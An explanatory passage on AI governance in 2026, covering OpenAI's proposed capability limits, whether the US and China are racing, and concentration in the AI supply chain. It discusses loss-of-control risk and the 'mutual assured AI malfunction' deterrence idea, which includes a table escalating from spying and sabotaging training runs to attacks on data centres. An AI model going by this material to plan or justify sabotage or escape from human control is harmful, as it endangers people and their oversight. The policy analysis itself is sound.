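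In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that shared standards are necessary so that more careful companies don't suffer "a competitive disadvantage".

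OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own progress on that measure despite the commercial sensitivity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If rivals also published their scores, each company could follow the others' progress before a release. But scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text in the same way, so they would have to agree on a test before an agreement on thresholds could rely on perplexity.

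OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. This promise is even vaguer than the one Anthropic gave up, which at least tied a pause to thresholds that outsiders could argue about.

### Does restraint protect the companies that call for it?

Some critics think these proposals serve the companies that make them. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. An audit or a legal department takes up a much larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's, so rules that look neutral can keep newcomers out.

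Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's November plan on these grounds. He argued that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let the incumbents write those rules and keep new competitors out. He also objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

Anthropic at least partly answers the critics in its scaling policy, where it says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed and opposes a race with a single winner. Incumbents would say these things whether or not they meant them, so the design of each rule is a better guide than their statements. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research holds back the leading companies, and if it applied only to them, it would give everyone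 else time to catch up. Audits and safety arguments, however, burden a challenger just as it reaches the frontier, when the companies already there will have had years to learn how to pass. The critics' charge is therefore much stronger against required audits and safety arguments than against a compulsory wait, and Congress could adopt either without the other.

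## Are the United States and China in an arms race over AI?

Cooperation between countries, the last of the three steps Amodei proposed in September, depends mostly on the United States and China. American politicians often say the two are already racing. If they are right, neither government can easily accept limits, because each would fear that the other was using the time to get ahead.

Scholars of war use "arms race" more strictly than politicians do. Samuel Huntington's essay *Arms Races* (1958) defines one as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by states with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) gives a rule that can be applied to military records. It counts two rivals as racing only if both raise military spending or troop numbers by at least 8% a year for three years running. Together,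 these definitions require that each side reacts to the other, that the build-up has a military purpose, and that it is abnormally fast.

### Reaction, purpose and pace

American AI policy is plainly made with China in mind. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 19 November 2026 he told a summit in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi Jinping, that America led the world in "superintelligence" and would not allow global rules to stifle it, according to *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

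China reacts to American chip policy. When the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips in November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms makers need. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets the extension as Beijing waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules.

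A trade dispute is not enough to make an arms race, which requires each side to build faster because the other does. The evidence for that is thin on the Chinese side. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best it may buy under licence, while it tries to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government trying to build as fast as possible would buy every good chip it could get. China's choice makes more sense as preparation for a long competition in which it doesn't want to depend on an American supplier.

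Military purpose is easier to find, but it explains only part of what the two countries are doing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The United States also wants military AI. But companies pay for most frontier development and sell the results to office workers and programmers. The same model can write advertisements and plan air strikes, so nobody can neatly divide its cost between civilian and military use. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls around AI fall short of those in the nuclear arms race.

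*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in training AI had doubled every year for nearly a decade. This is far above the 8% growth the rule requires, but it is mostly private money. Total military spending grew by less than 8% in both 2023 and 2024, the two years for which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates are easiest to compare. American spending rose 2.3% in 2023 and 5.7% in 2024, and Chinese spending rose 6.0% and 7.0%. These totals could hide a surge in spending on military AI, for which China publishes no figure.

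China may also be unable to keep up the pace. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The November rules put both sources under scrutiny, so up to about two-fifths of the expected total is in doubt.

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He has a political interest in saying that the restrictions work, but both estimates could be right, because Chinese developers can train on foreign chips and learn from published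 research.

The rivalry only partly meets the definition of an arms race. It is intense, it has a military side, and private spending on it is growing very fast. But nobody has shown that the Chinese government is hurrying towards superintelligence because it thinks the American government is.

### Why a country might choose to race

People who want the United States to race usually accept that haste is dangerous, but they think a Chinese lead would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the technology safer, because the country ahead could give up part of its lead to pause and work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. In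 his view, such a lead would let Washington negotiate an international safety regime.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this, since the leader in it takes more care the further ahead it is. Bessent makes the more immediate argument that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use to break into computers. Such attacks are a reason to have good defensive AI, but defenders can get that without being first to superintelligence.

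Rendall and colleagues question whether China would do nothing while a rival acquires the power to dictate terms, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires. They also question whether the United States could then frighten Beijing into accepting a safety regime or disarm it without intolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. A lead makes people safer only if its holder uses it to work on safety, but the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and, in their judgement, has shown little concern for alignment.

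The last objection is about one administration, and another might behave differently. The plan also requires China to do nothing in response, which is a harder problem because it would remain under any president.

### Three dangers of racing

The title of Rendall and colleagues' paper refers to the dangers of a country losing the race, the race causing a war, and people losing control of the machines.

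The risk of losing is by itself a weak argument against racing, because a country that doesn't race can also fall behind, and probably more easily. The risk counts against racing only if American haste provokes China into an effort it would not otherwise have made.

War could come in several ways. AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership, is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, whose numbers each side knows roughly, so two governments could look at the same AI programmes and both conclude that they would win. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, which would tempt a frightened government to fire its missiles before it lost them. The political scientist James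 Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such a search even if a superintelligence conducted it. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear alone might make governments quicker to fire. They also list ways AI could help to keep the peace, such as monitoring arms agreements or reducing misjudgement. Their case that AI could lead to war is plausible but speculative.

They consider losing control of AI the worst and newest danger. A race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, moves money away from it and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in a race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

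Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is against a country's own interest. They think its advocates understate the risks and overstate the benefits of winning. The winner might not be able to dominate the loser, partly because spies could soon copy its advances. They conclude that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk. If spying cuts a lead to a few months, that weakens two arguments for racing, because the leader would not have enough time to dominate the world or to spend long on safety.

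Much of this disagreement is about how China would respond, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American lead in safe superintelligence is worth 100 to the United States, and a disaster is worth 0. If neither country races, America has a 60% chance of being first and the chance of disaster is 5%. If only one races, its chance of being first rises by 20 percentage points and the chance of disaster is 10%. If both race, America's chance of being first is 60% again, but the chance of disaster is 15%.

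If America's choice can't change China's, America gains by racing when it values a Chinese lead at less than 75, whether China races or holds back. Most American hawks value it at far less, so racing makes sense to them. But if China will race only if America does, racing leaves America's chance of being first at 60% and triples the danger. Even someone who values a Chinese lead at 0, the same as extinction, should then prefer holding back, which is worth 57, to racing, which is worth 51.

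A hawk and a dove could therefore agree about the risks of AI and about the Chinese Communist Party but still disagree about racing because they guess differently about Beijing.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the hawks' guess is wrong and dangerous. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) he writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Believing the story can make it true. If American officials believe it, they drop safety rules and tighten controls on chips. Chinese officials then conclude that the United States is seeking dominance and speed up, which looks like proof that the Americans were right.

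Rendall and colleagues accept this argument and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare the companies with earlier groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat and gained by exaggerating it. They also point out that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

One reply is that states would compete even if nobody talked about a race. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have to guard their relative power because no world government protects them. China's ambitions also predate the current American talk of a race. Its national AI plan of July 2017 aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government's silence about superintelligence proves little, because a government that hoped to win in secret would also keep quiet.

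These replies show that China wants to be strong in AI, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that it is rushing to build superintelligence first. The few orders for H200 chips suggest that it isn't. The best recent evidence for the hawks is China's reaction to the calls for a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post. He did accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Opposing a general slowdown is not the same as wanting to win no matter what, but his position would still worry an American government that was considering a pause.

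Xi's public position is harder to classify. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has proposed an open-source AI community for developing countries in the BRICS group. The proposal sounds cooperative, but it is also a bid for influence because it would make many countries users of Chinese AI.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The history of nuclear weapons offers two cases in which one side misjudged its rival. They turned out differently from what one might hope.

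The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 largely because it feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. Many of the project's scientists had fled from Hitler. That same year, the German authorities decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. Work continued after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July and dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. By then the project had cost about $2 billion.

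By the time Germany was no longer a rival, the United States had other reasons to continue the Manhattan Project: it was still at war with Japan, officials had begun to think about the Soviet Union, and it had spent a great deal of money on a bomb that was nearly finished. This applies even more strongly to AI, because frontier developers have customers and shareholders and would have strong reasons to continue even if China gave up AI. Proof that a rival isn't racing may be necessary for a slowdown, but it is unlikely to be enough.

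AI development also differs from the Manhattan Project in important ways. One government controlled that project and could have closed it with an order, whereas several companies build AI and sell it to the public. The bomb was a single device that either worked or didn't, but an AI project will have no clear completion date.

Hendrycks and colleagues take another lesson from the project. Some of its scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, decided that a risk above about three in a million would be unacceptable. Calculations put the real risk lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues date this discussion to after Germany's defeat, but Compton's memoir places it in the summer of 1942, when the fear of a German bomb was strong. If his memory was right, people in a desperate race can still insist on a very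 low risk. However, the project's scientists could calculate the danger from known physics, an advantage that AI developers lack.

The "missile gap", one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' Cold War examples, was the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs then helped show that the United States was ahead.

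The United States kept building missiles after the gap proved to be imaginary, and it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, so the gap that American officials had imagined in 1958 had become real. The American programme was not the only cause, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

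This is the best historical support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. The US Air Force, which made the most alarming estimates, stood to gain new missiles from them, much as AI companies may gain lighter regulation from talk of China. People today are better informed in one way, because many Chinese developers publish their models and American researchers can test them directly, which they couldn't do with Soviet missiles. But satellites can't photograph the models that laboratories keep to themselves, and those would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

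### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose both a race and a ban. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the dangerous abilities it would forbid, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because they expect that China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the United States to start giving it orders, and that many of the researchers the project needed would be Chinese citizens.

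Their alternative is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. They argue that if one state tries to build superintelligence before everyone else, its rivals have a reason to stop the project, because they would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI and at its mercy if it kept control. The rivals also have the means, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to protect. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. A government that understands this would expect to lose its investment, so it wouldn't make the attempt.

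The rivals would not begin with bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic actions:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Secret sabotage | Spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing a model's weights |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, shutting down cooling systems or power plants |
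| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or the plant that powers it |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues would strengthen the stalemate through agreements between states. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. AI powers could likewise promise not to fortify their data centres. They could also tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a site that only ran chatbots. The stalemate would delay superintelligence while states worked out how to verify each other's conduct, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to last for decades.

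*Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) "already describes" the position of the AI powers. This is hard to reconcile with the American president announcing a bid for dominance at a summit in China. He would be unlikely to do that if his government expected China to wreck the bid.

The first difficulty is detection. A state would have to notice when a rival's AI systems began designing their own successors with little human help, and this work could run on the same chips that serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program. But they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, and stronger protection will also make it harder for rival governments to spy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that more efficient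 methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, with no giant data centre to watch.

The threshold for an attack is a deeper problem. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research is becoming automated gradually, and American companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Under MAIM, a project is at risk as soon as "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so each rival sets its own threshold. A low threshold could let ordinary commercial progress provoke an attack, while a high one may mean the warning comes too late to act on. Without a shared definition, MAIM could cause the conflicts it is meant to prevent, and Hendrycks and colleagues do say that states should define the threshold together.

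Secrecy makes this worse. The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, but secret sabotage has to go unnoticed to work. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a nervous government could just as easily mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate.

The threat to escalate may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They also doubt that many leaders take superintelligence seriously enough yet, and a leader who thinks it is science fiction will not risk anything to prevent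 it.

If physical attack isn't credible, deterrence has to rest on hacking, which may only cause delay. Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. Analysts think it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months and continued enriching. A developer with a backup copy of its model might recover even faster. Repeated attacks could still slow a project, and a government might welcome a delay of even a few months, but relying on sabotage to stop a determined rival would be rash.

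### The dialogue since September

Rendall and colleagues prefer cooperation on safety, which they think might succeed even if broader agreements fail. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that guarded American nuclear weapons against unauthorised use.

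In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one calls it AI and says "in" November.

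On 10 November Bessent said he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping people in command, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange would be useful even to governments that kept competing, because a test for dangerous behaviour helps any government that has it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes at one point and only "major" military action at another. A single drone strike would fall under the first description but probably not the second. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks contains the agreement. In its own account, China said that the technology should remain under human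 control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The Czech report adds that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

A promise about how armies use AI would not slow the technology's development, even if both sides kept it, but it might reduce the danger of accidental war. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions belong to people. Requiring an officer to approve each target offers little protection if the officer has only ten seconds to decide.

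There is little evidence that the promised second round of talks took place. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, after a first round in September led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. But in December the Free Press Journal, again relaying the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear, and said Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

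The incident channel may be the more useful of the two, because a government gives up little by warning a rival about an accident, and the warning could prevent a panic. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Without that agreement, an official who learned of another breach like the one at Hugging Face would have to decide alone whether it was serious enough to admit to a rival.

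## Who controls the computing that AI runs on?

The United States can hold back China's AI industry because so few companies make advanced chips. Having so few suppliers also makes people fear a monopoly over the computing that AI runs on. How close anyone is to such a monopoly depends on the part of the supply chain.

### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent. A market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

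Market concentration can be scored by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results, which gives the largest supplier most of the weight. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper that compares the layers of the AI supply chain, reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that do AI's calculations. That company, evidently Nvidia, contributes 86 × 86 = 7,396 points. A single rival with the other 14% would add 196 points, while fourteen rivals with 1% each would add only 14. The market therefore scores between about 7,400 and 7,600, however the rivals divide the remaining share. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it, about 1.3 here.

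The result depends on what counts as the market. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes just over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia, a share that would contribute only about 3,600 points. The two figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Those chips add to the world's computing power, but analysts who track sales may leave them out.

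### From models to minerals

Akimitsu gives these scores for five layers:

| Layer | What it does | Who leads | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Answers requests from people and programs | The largest provider has 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | Rents out computers in data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix has about 57%; Samsung and Micron have the rest | 4,174 |
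| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory into one working accelerator | TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, has 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | Prints the finest circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, a Dutch toolmaker, has 100% | 10,000 |

Akimitsu finds that control of the AI supply chain becomes more concentrated closer to the physical inputs. Models are the least concentrated layer, although most public argument about AI monopolies concerns the companies that build them.

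For minerals he counts countries instead of companies. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which gives a score of 9,804. For other minerals, he compares the ore in the ground with mining and refining:

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
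| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves, so geology can't explain its position. It has two decades of investment and experience in refining, and it can undercut newcomers until they fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Countries outside China could start again, because gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Restarting production would take years, though, and a new mine can take more than a decade.

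Controlling such a mineral gives little power over the price of AI. If an input accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that can't get the input at all can't make the chip. Akimitsu therefore thinks the danger is a loss of supply. China has already restricted its gallium exports.

Electricity is scarce, but no company has a monopoly on connections to the grid. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection, and about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed capacity is in the queue. This wait helps determine who can open a data centre and when.

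### How far to trust the scores

The figure for model usage is the least reliable. It comes from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Chinese models drew about 66% of the activity there that month. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Chinese models are often cheaper, which explains some of the gap, but OpenRouter also doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or buy from Anthropic directly. The whole market for models may well be more concentrated than 1,150 suggests.

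Akimitsu labels each figure by its quality. The gallium figure comes from official statistics, the cloud score uses revenue as a stand-in for computers, and several chip figures are analysts' estimates. The packaging score is the square of TSMC's 90% share. Like his other calculations, it leaves out the squares of small suppliers' shares, so if the 90% is right, the score can understate concentration but not exaggerate it.

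The switch from companies to countries exaggerates the rise, because combining suppliers always raises the score. In 2025, Chinese developers released 48% of the frontier models in Akimitsu's sample and American developers 41%, so the score is at least 4,000 by country, compared with about 490 by developer. Counting memory by country too would raise its score from 4,174 to roughly 6,600, because South Korea has two of the makers. Counting China as a single supplier of gallium makes sense when Beijing decides who may export it, but the result isn't comparable with a score for competing companies.

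Concentration also does not rise at every step. Five companies hold 90% of the market for silicon wafers, the discs on which chipmakers print circuits. If their shares were equal, wafers would score only about 1,600. Copper mining is less concentrated than cloud services. But the companies in packaging and lithography have no close rivals by any measure, and those findings matter most for a monopoly.

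### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips after they leave their makers. To add up different kinds of chips, it converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's top speed in a simple kind of arithmetic by the speed of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because it leaves out differences in memory and software.

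Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s. Chips that Google designed itself account for almost 4 million of that.

Ownership is still far from a monopoly. Meta has roughly a tenth of the total, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Depending on how those three divide it, and allowing for many small owners, the HHI is between about 1,150 and 1,600. That is below the American threshold, although the rise of eight percentage points in less than two years is quick.

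A company can also own less of its computing than these figures suggest. Epoch AI assigns a data centre to the company that controls it, even if outside investors own part of it or lenders hold it as security. A company that fell behind on its debts could lose machines that the figures count as its own.

### Who uses them?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, so a list of owners leaves out two of the most important developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, covers five American developers and estimates the compute that each had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025:

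| Developer | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing. The OpenAI figure is better because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computers can draw, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

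Google owned about three times as much compute as its AI laboratory used. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's models. The rest also has to run other services, such as recommendations. Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

The five best estimates add up to 6.1 million, but the share of the world's compute this represents depends on which published total is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gives more than 15 million, and Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million chips had been sold by the end of 2025.

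Dates explain some of this because the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so a few months make a large difference. Counting chips sold rather than chips running also changes the result. Epoch AI generally counts a chip once its maker books the sale, which may happen when the chip reaches a company that assembles servers. The five developers used 31% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to start running, about 16 million were in operation by then, and the developers used 38% of the world's working AI compute. If chips take six months, about 12 million were in operation and the developers used 51%. The May newsletter concludes that their share was probably under half, which fits all but the six-month delay.

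OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute is likely to grow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the last two years, faster than the world's. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and chip production or investment might not keep up. But two developers could come to use most of the world's AI compute while its ownership stayed divided among the companies they rent it from.

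The three positions give a company different kinds of power. An owner can refuse to renew a lease, and a tenant can take its business elsewhere if another owner has spare capacity. A laboratory inside a larger company doesn't depend on an outside landlord, but it competes for chips with its parent's other businesses. Companies also hold several positions at once. Google rents chips to its rival Anthropic, and both rent capacity from SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for an entire data centre and part of another.

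### Where are they?

The five largest owners are all American, so computing is more concentrated when counted by country. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's October 2026 study of customs records, is that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Those two shares alone would give an HHI of nearly 5,300.

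Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to around 9%, close to the customs estimate.

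The 15% comes from Epoch AI's older count of large computing clusters by location, which put the American share at about three-quarters in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as minimums because China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe. Given this uncertainty, China's actual share could be twice the estimate, but it couldn't match the American share.

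China is also unlikely to catch up soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

### A map of who depends on whom

Market shares don't show which companies rely on one another. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace these relationships from public documents. They started with 36 developers of large models and used a program to search Google for each developer's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded every relationship it found. After cleaning the data, they had a map of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

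The researchers checked 50 of the recorded relationships by hand. They fully confirmed 45 and found one error, while the sources for the other four were no longer available or could not be checked. Most of what the map includes is therefore probably accurate, but it is less clear what the map leaves out.

Google has the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also lies most often on the shortest path between two other organisations. TSMC ranks as the furthest upstream, meaning it supplies the most to others compared with what it receives. American government agencies, which mostly buy, rank near the bottom on this measure.

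To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the network into communities whose members share many of the same partners. They then counted each organisation's links to other communities, since the failure of a well-connected organisation could spread widely. Google leads again, with 574 such links, ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Among links that concern chips and computing, Nvidia leads with 165, followed by its main rival, AMD, with 48.

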